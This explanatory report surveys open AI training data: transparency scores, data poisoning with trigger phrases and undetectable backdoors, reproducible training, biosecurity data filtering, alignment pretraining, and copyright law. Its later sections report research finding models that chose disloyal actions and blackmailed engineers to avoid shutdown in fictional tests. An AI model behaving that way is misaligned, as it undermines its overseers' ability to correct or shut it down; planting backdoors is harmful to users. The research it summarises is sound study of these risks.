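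Publishing the data did not make the correction quick, though. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began after an outside party had noticed suspicious content and failed to get anyone to act. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before they came out, although security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it has time to fix the problem. Until LAION took the list down, anyone who wanted the images could also have used it to find them.

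LAION also could not recall the copies that people had already made. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to stop an open dataset from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. Models trained on the old version stayed in use too. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easy to get until the company Runway removed it in August 2024.

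### How much developers disclose

Most developers don't publish enough for outsiders to make such checks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly survey by university researchers, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each listed kind of information they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

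Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Four of the 13 companies had not been in the 2024 edition. Of the nine that had, seven scored lower, but IBM and Writer scored much higher. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, which average a fall of about 6 points, a third of the headline figure. Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 that its corpus held 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025.

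Companies disclose least about their training data. Five indicators cover a corpus's size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders can get it, and whether they could rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. IBM met all five and scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose this much and stay in business, at least if it sells mainly to other companies.

Islam and Zaman applied the 24 indicators that concern pretraining to 41 model releases. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.07 points and the 27 open-weight ones 5.19. The gap is partly true by definition, because access to training data and code helped decide both a release's category and its score. The changes over time are more informative:

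| Family | Type | Scores of successive releases (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | Open-weight | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Mistral | Open-weight | 1, 1, 3 |
| Phi | Open-weight | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| K2 | Fully open | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Fully open | 16, 16 |
| OLMo | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |

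From one release to the next, developers lost a previously earned point 38 times and gained a new one 28 times. The entire net loss of 10 points comes from the open-weight families, while the fully open ones broke even. The loss is modest, at less than half a point per release.

A developer loses a point when its newer documents give too little information, even if it hasn't withdrawn the old ones. Meta's report on the first Llama named the sources of its training text and gave the share of each, but its later reports do not. Publishing a corpus also doesn't guarantee a clear description of it. Of the 14 fully open releases, none met the requirement to report which languages the data contained, and only three met the requirement to report its subjects.

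### Planted text in a corpus too large to read

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that supporters of fully open models rely too heavily on a comparison with open-source software. Anyone can read an open-source program's code, look for malicious lines, and rebuild the program to confirm that the released version matches. Neither check is practical for a language model. Its training data is too large to inspect in enough depth, and a reader can't tell from a document what effect it will have on the model.

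But people who know what they are looking for can search a corpus that is too large to read. Thiel could find abuse images among billions of links because child protection organisations had fingerprints to compare them with. Outsiders found the leaked science questions in Soofi S's training data because they had the test.

Data poisoning is harder to detect. Someone plants documents that teach a model to misbehave, often only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and an auditor doesn't know which phrase or behaviour to look for. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean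 text as the smallest.

If the number of planted documents stays the same as corpora grow, they become harder to find. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens contains about 20 billion documents, so 250 planted ones would be one in 80 million. But the experiments did not include the largest models, and gibberish may be easier to induce than subtler harm.

Automatic screening can miss harmful data too. Zingg and colleagues cite work on hiding planted material from inspection, and a theoretical result that even someone who has the whole model cannot detect some backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

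They also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Cloud and colleagues on models that learn from other models' output. In one experiment, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. Neither a reader nor a filter would find any reference to owls in the numbers. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, which limits the danger. Still, fully open models often train on text that less open models wrote, and publishing that text would not necessarily reveal what traits it passes on.

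Publishing training data is more useful after something has gone wrong. Once a user discovers a phrase that makes a model misbehave, anyone can search a published corpus for it, find the documents responsible, and warn other developers who trained on them. With a closed corpus, only the developer can do this. Zingg and colleagues point out that even when the documents are found, it may be impossible to prove who planted them, because the developer may have collected them unknowingly. The developer may also have to train the model again, because less expensive ways of removing the behaviour are unreliable.

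### Matching a model to its data

Even if auditors could establish that a published corpus was clean, the developer might also have trained the model on other text. Auditors could check by repeating the training, but that costs as much as the original run and produces slightly different weights each time.

A model retrained on the same data can differ slightly from the original because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different chips do so in different orders. Over thousands of training steps, the small differences build up. An auditor whose retrained model differs slightly from the published one can't tell whether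 rounding or a little undisclosed data caused the difference.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn removed this ambiguity for a model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every addition, the random numbers and the sequence of the training text, so that an ordinary computer gets exactly the same result as the original cluster. They published the full pretraining dataset, a copy of the model every 100 steps, and a fingerprint of its state at each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay a step and compare fingerprints. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so a full check requires many people to replay different parts.

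Together, those people would have to check nearly every step. If a developer had tampered with 250 steps and auditors checked a random 1% of the run, they would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the developer had tampered with only one step, the chance would be 1%. One step is enough to matter because each processes nearly 5 million tokens on average, which is easily enough to include a few hundred documents.

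This kind of training also takes much longer. Donaghy and colleagues put the computing time at about five times that of ordinary training, but that excludes the time spent computing fingerprints. With fingerprints on, as in the actual run, their cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than the 1.136 million for ordinary software. Even at five times the computing time, Soofi S would have needed about 1.3 million GPU-hours instead of 253,000. Partly because training was so slow, OPEN-1B trained on only a tenth as much text as the similar OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower.

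Auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary software for the arithmetic. The published run covers only pretraining, so it does not show whether the method would work for post-training.

Zingg and colleagues consider OPEN-1B's method too inefficient for frontier models. They are right that users of nearly all current models can't confirm what data produced the weights. But the main obstacle is now inefficiency, which could be reduced. For instance, Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate almost all of the fingerprinting delay by computing fingerprints on the GPUs.

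A different approach, attested training, runs the training code in a protected part of a chip, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The public can fully check such a record only if the developer publishes the data, so open data would become more valuable if attestation became easier.

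Both methods could catch a developer who secretly added data, but neither would reveal poisoned data in the published corpus, because an exact replay would reproduce the poison's effects.

### Does openness help attackers?

Zingg and colleagues also argue that openness gives attackers useful information, but their evidence is much stronger for published weights than for published data. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need the training data to cheaply remove a model's safety training, search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, or keep using a vulnerable version after the developer has fixed it.

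Publishing the data adds smaller risks. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages that are rare in the training data, and a published corpus would show an attacker which languages those are. But an attacker could also find out by trying several. Publishing the filtering rules is probably riskier, because someone who knows them can write harmful text that passes the filters. This matters because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer has released the weights.

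A developer could publish the corpus and keep the filter secret, but this would make faults like the one in C4's filter harder for outsiders to find. Zingg and colleagues do not measure how much any of these disclosures helps attackers, and they call for research that would.

A developer could also publish the data and keep the weights private. That would avoid most of the dangers they describe and still let outsiders search the corpus, but without the weights, outsiders couldn't check that the model was trained on it. Zingg and colleagues list no notable model released this way.

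### Closed corpora drawn from the same web

A corpus can contain harmful material even if it is kept secret. Amazon told US Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that in 2025 it had found 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material in public web data gathered for training. That is hundreds of times the number in LAION-5B, but the two figures are not comparable because Amazon and LAION searched different data in different ways.

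Amazon removed the material before training its models and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. This was a better outcome than at LAION, whose filters let abuse images into a public dataset. But Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that, according to child safety officials, Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could make it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims. The Stanford researchers could give the authorities the web addresses of the images in LAION-5B because the dataset consisted of links.

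Closed corpora can be poisoned too. An attacker without access to the corpus can post documents on public websites and wait for crawlers to collect them. Secrecy gives the developer some protection, because the attacker can't check whether the documents got in or study the filters in advance. Wan and colleagues report that Google gives the risk of poisoning as a reason for not disclosing details of its training data.

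It is unclear how much this protection helps, because outsiders can't measure how much planted text a closed corpus contains. A company that can afford thorough screening may well have a cleaner corpus than an open project, but its users have to trust the company's claim that it does.

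## Should dangerous data be withheld from open datasets?

Even a corpus with no planted text can contain accurate information that could help someone do harm, such as detailed research on dangerous viruses. A developer can leave this material out of a model's training set, or whoever holds the data can restrict public access to it. Leaving it out changes what that model learns, but other people can still get the material and train the finished model on it.

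Experiments suggest that filtering a subject out of training data keeps a model from learning it, and that the protection probably lasts longest when the missing data is hard to obtain. This supports restricting a small amount of new data about pathogens, but not removing every unpleasant page from public corpora, since models that have seen some harmful examples can be easier to make safe.

### Removing biology from a language model's training data

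Attackers can undo an open-weight model's safety training with few resources because the training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, including text related to biological threats for some models and leaving it out for others.

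The full filter had two stages. Software first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. About 92% of documents were not flagged, so the classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as the training itself.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak version used the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier therefore rated nearly half of what the keywords flagged there as harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents,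 partly because useful documents often contain a few unwanted words.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% without knowing the biology by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

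The filtered models showed no measured loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Fan and colleagues found a loss after removing medical websites, which suggests that any such effects are most likely to appear in subjects related to the removed text.

Filtering also lasted much longer than earlier safeguards, which other researchers had undone with at most a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

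But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a prompt that contained the answer. The model adds less danger here, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. The weakness could even be useful for closed models, because a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts.

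O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect finding good data to be the main obstacle. The datasets and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

### Removing viruses from protein models

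Viral protein sequences are much easier to obtain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that process chains of amino acids much as a language model processes text. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids in a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without the viral ones.

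Filtering out viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected other tasks. In one task, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does, and their score was the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 with viral training data, but by only 0.071 without it. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because they learned more from the viral data when it was included.

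The losses were uneven across virus families. Retroviruses alone accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss of skill at filling in viral proteins. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, the models regained nearly all of their lost performance. This took between $47 and $79 of computing time for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but protein models are usually small. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the sequences because most are already in the public domain.

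They also estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. If so, computing costs are not much of a barrier to undoing either filter, and any lasting protection has to come from the difficulty of getting the data. Filtering should therefore protect most where the removed data is rare, expensive or private. Neither team tested this directly, since both used data they already had.

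Better training methods could raise an attacker's computing cost. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to make such text less probable. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model protected only by filtering. If the same factor applied to a $100 job, it would still cost only about $2,000. The method would help more if it also forced an attacker to find 20 times as much scarce data. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a related idea. They added false biology to the training text, which often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

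Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2, which models DNA, was built without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. The exclusions weakened both models on virus-related tasks, but another team later improved Evo 2's predictions about viruses that infect humans by training it on some of the missing genomes. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), but this justification is weak when anyone can download the missing data.

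### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

If filtering depends on scarce data, governments could try to keep the most dangerous data scarce. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main safeguards |
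|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Users with verified identities | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
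| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | Analysis inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | How altered versions of potential pandemic viruses exceed natural ones in these respects | Users screened in advance | Secure facility with the strictest identity checks |

The secure facilities are called trusted research environments. Researchers send their code to the data, and staff or software check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so nobody could release those models as open-weight.

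For other models, though, the levels could make open release easier. If attackers can't get the data they need to undo a filter, developers have less reason to keep a filtered model's weights private.

The proposal covers only new data, and its supporters want most biology to remain open. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) says that unrestricted access has generally served science and society well and should continue in almost all fields. It also calls for governments to review the restrictions regularly. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the abstract of the *Science* paper, they endorsed an earlier, more general call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which included a system of data access control.

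Controlling data could be an effective way to control biological AI tools. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that these tools will keep needing large datasets, because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to program them directly. Computing power and code are also much easier to get than new laboratory measurements. But *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, since design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

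Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They base their upper levels on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence. Some existing models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce and spread. If larger models can predict the most worrying traits this way, the upper levels would restrict the wrong data.

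### Outbreaks, existing copies and unequal access

Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions during a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, points out that a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the threat was.

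The genome would probably have been BDL-1 data, so the delay might have been short. Studies of how mutations affected infection could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. An exception that took effect automatically when health authorities reported a new disease would avoid waiting for a panel. It would also make the data permanently public, since nobody could recall the copies when the outbreak ended.

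The same difficulty applies to everything scientists have already published. Public databases hold so many viral sequences that restricting new ones might make little difference for years, which makes BDL-1 the hardest level to justify. BDL-1 would also cover new structures of viral proteins, which laboratories now deposit in the free Protein Data Bank. The case for restricting data is stronger at BDL-3 and BDL-4, which mostly cover specialised measurements that take money and expertise to produce.

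When dangerous data is already public and can't be withdrawn, the alternative is to control access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, describes a proposal from NTI, a security nonprofit, to restrict biological AI tools according to their risk. This would protect against misuse of capable models trained on public data, but it would limit the open release that many biologists rely on.

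Jassi Pannu, who helped write the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data for anonymous download. Some legitimate researchers would find access harder to get than others. Secure facilities with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use. Scientists abroad could still be at a disadvantage. According to the episode notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the framework's authors, most high-level data comes from the United States, so American officials would decide many of the requests.

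Experience with access committees is discouraging. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that decisions are arbitrary and hard to appeal. When satellite images became easier to obtain, scientists with fewer resources gained the most, and such scientists would probably lose the most from extra paperwork for dangerous data. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to an independent body.

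They would have the scientist in charge choose a dataset's initial level before data collection starts. A local or regional committee would review that choice, and a new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and judge the most worrying cases. The board would be independent of the NIH, which funds much of the research, and its rules would bind private companies too. Pannu told Axios that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data is risky and have to guess what to exclude.

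How well those rules work depends largely on how clear they are. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policies for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, yet they base their own levels on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They expect the board to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. *Virologist Opinions* warns that badly designed rules could stifle useful research without reducing the risk much. Starting with BDL-4 and a narrow part of BDL-3 would limit that danger and show whether the committees can work quickly before they take on more data.

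### Harmful examples and the behaviour of models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A model needs particular facts to answer a question about virology, but it can be rude or deceptive without them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added harmful text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a clean web corpus plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including training on preference data and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts, where lower is better:

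| Training data | Untreated | Weak steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before treatment but much less toxic after it. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data. The best share for a large model could be quite different, and ordinary web corpora may already contain enough abusive text.

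Developers can also keep harmful material but add context to it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered their data, rewrote harmful web pages with explanations, turned harmful requests into examples of refusal and tagged unsafe passages. Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks on their models from 38.8% to 8.4%. O'Brien and colleagues later tested some of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas it can't reproduce precise facts it never learned.

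A related worry is that texts about AI could make models misbehave. The web contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from such texts how an AI is expected to behave and then behaves that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their starting point for comparison. They removed most text about AI from one version's training data. To the data for two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, for example whether to make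 its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The column for new scenarios shows the fairer test, because the team had written no documents to match them. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they include both the harmful idea and the reason to reject it.

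The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This resembles the 4chan result, but Tice and colleagues can't fully explain it and trained each version only once. Training on the good examples also lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting well over a long job, so the results may not carry over to AI agents.

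Anthropic suspects that the same thing happened to one of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company traces this behavior mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Outsiders can't check that explanation because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. Tice and colleagues released their models and documents, so other researchers can repeat their comparison.

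Some writing about AI may still be worth filtering. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. This is closer to the biology case, because the risk comes from specific knowledge. A developer can leave such papers out of a training set while researchers continue to publish and read them.

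## What do law and consent require of an open dataset?

Somebody other than the compiler holds rights in nearly every page of a web corpus. To publish a page as open data in the strict sense, the compiler needs a licence from the page's author, and even a licence does not resolve the privacy concerns of people described on the page. Without a licence, developers in the United States and Europe have a better chance of defending private copying for training than publication of the same text in a dataset. An open project can therefore face a greater legal risk than a company that trains on the same pages and keeps its corpus secret.

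### Whose permission a web page needs

Suppose a gardener writes a post about an old apple variety on a commercial blogging site. The post includes a photograph taken by a stranger and shared under a CC BY licence. It also mentions that a neighbour, identified by name, gave up pruning after a stroke. A crawler saves the page, and a research group later publishes it in a corpus.

| Who | What they control | When it matters |
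|---|---|---|
| The gardener | Copyright in the words | Whenever someone copies the post |
| The photographer | Copyright in the picture | If the dataset includes the picture |
| The blogging site | Its servers and terms of service | When the crawler visits |
| The neighbour | Personal data, under privacy law | When someone collects, stores or publishes the page |
| The research group | Any rights in the selection and arrangement | When others copy the corpus |

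The gardener's copyright begins as soon as the post is written, without notice or registration. It covers the wording but not the facts, so anyone may describe the same apple in their own words. The site usually has only a licence to display the post, so its permission to crawl can't replace the gardener's permission to republish it. Licensing the post doesn't oblige the site to admit crawlers.

The photographer has already given permission on condition that users give credit, but the neighbour hasn't given permission, and the gardener can't give it for them. Creative Commons licences expressly exclude other people's privacy rights, so including this sentence can be unlawful even if everything in the corpus is openly licensed.

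### What a collection licence covers

The research group may hold rights of its own. Baack and colleagues explain that in some jurisdictions, people who collect and arrange existing material gain rights in the arrangement, such as the European Union's database right. But a group can license only the rights it holds. FineWeb and TxT360, like Dolma, use ODC-By, a licence for the collection that, as Kandpal and colleagues point out, doesn't cover the individual documents. Including the gardener's post in FineWeb therefore doesn't change the post's copyright.

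Old books can pose the reverse problem, since they may be free of copyright but hard to get. Baack and colleagues cite an estimate that about 480,000 American books are in the public domain because their owners didn't renew the copyright, but nobody has identified which ones. Google scanned many public-domain books with partner libraries, yet outsiders can't download them freely in bulk. Institutions that get access often have to sign agreements limiting how they may use the text.

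### How false licence labels spread

People also attach open licences to works they don't own, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. Suppose someone copies the gardener's post into a dataset and marks the whole upload "MIT licence". A developer merges that dataset into a larger one and copies the label. Another developer filters the larger dataset for permissive licences and keeps the post. Both developers may be acting in good faith, but the mistaken label looks more reliable the more often it appears.

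Such errors are common. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project that Longpre leads, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% lacked a licence and more than half of the licence labels were wrong.

To avoid false licence labels, Kandpal and colleagues used a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts, and chose by hand more than 2,000 YouTube channels that published their own openly licensed speech. These channels still yielded over 1.1 million videos. They also rejected OpenAlex, a research catalogue whose licence information is known to be unreliable.

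Even careful checking can miss copyrighted text, because a US government report may be in the public domain but quote a novel that is not. Licences such as CC BY require credit, which a dataset can give by listing each document's author, but nobody yet has a dependable way to credit the documents that contributed to a particular answer from a model.

### Fair use in American courts

A developer without a licence needs an exception to copyright. In the United States the main one is fair use, which judges decide case by case. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

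Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated copies the company kept in a central library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

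Both companies won on training, although PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) calls these rulings opposite. The judges disagreed mainly about what kind of market harm counts. Each decision depended on the evidence in its own case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic was paying for how it got the books, not for training on them, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use.

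The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Both services let lawyers search court opinions, which have no copyright. Westlaw's editors also write headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. ROSS's contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos.

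In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. The trial judge had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and found the copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of them. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its customers, but the appeals court treated training as a step towards a rival product. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

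People disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Mills goes further and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading seems too broad, because ROSS was a direct competitor with a very similar purpose, and the court noted that its product did not generate new text. The decision also doesn't bind judges in California or New York.

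Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger in the first half of its ruling. Merger is the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That part of the ruling may matter more than the second half to people who build open datasets. Court opinions and other public records are among the safest sources, but anyone who collects them from a commercial service has to remove the summaries and notes that its editors added.

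The next major decision may come from Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Library associations, Public Knowledge and Authors Alliance support the AI companies, publishers, writers' guilds and record companies support the plaintiffs, and the Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. Williams (2026) writes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question remains unsettled until higher courts rule.

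### The European exception and its opt-out

European law gives developers a more definite rule. A 2019 copyright directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to extract information. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else with lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners of online material must reserve it in a machine-readable way.

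The photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, which made the list of image links described earlier, has tested both articles. To build the list, LAION downloaded each picture, used software to check that it matched its caption, and kept the link and caption but not the picture. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency whose website said in ordinary language that automated downloading was banned.

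A Hamburg court rejected Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024. However, Pukas and Nordemann (2024), in *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*, note that the court refused to treat the downloads as temporary copies, which a separate exception allows. The appeal court also sided with LAION in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that LAION qualified for the research exception as a non-commercial association. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*, the court found that the general exception applied too, because the agency's ban was not machine-readable.

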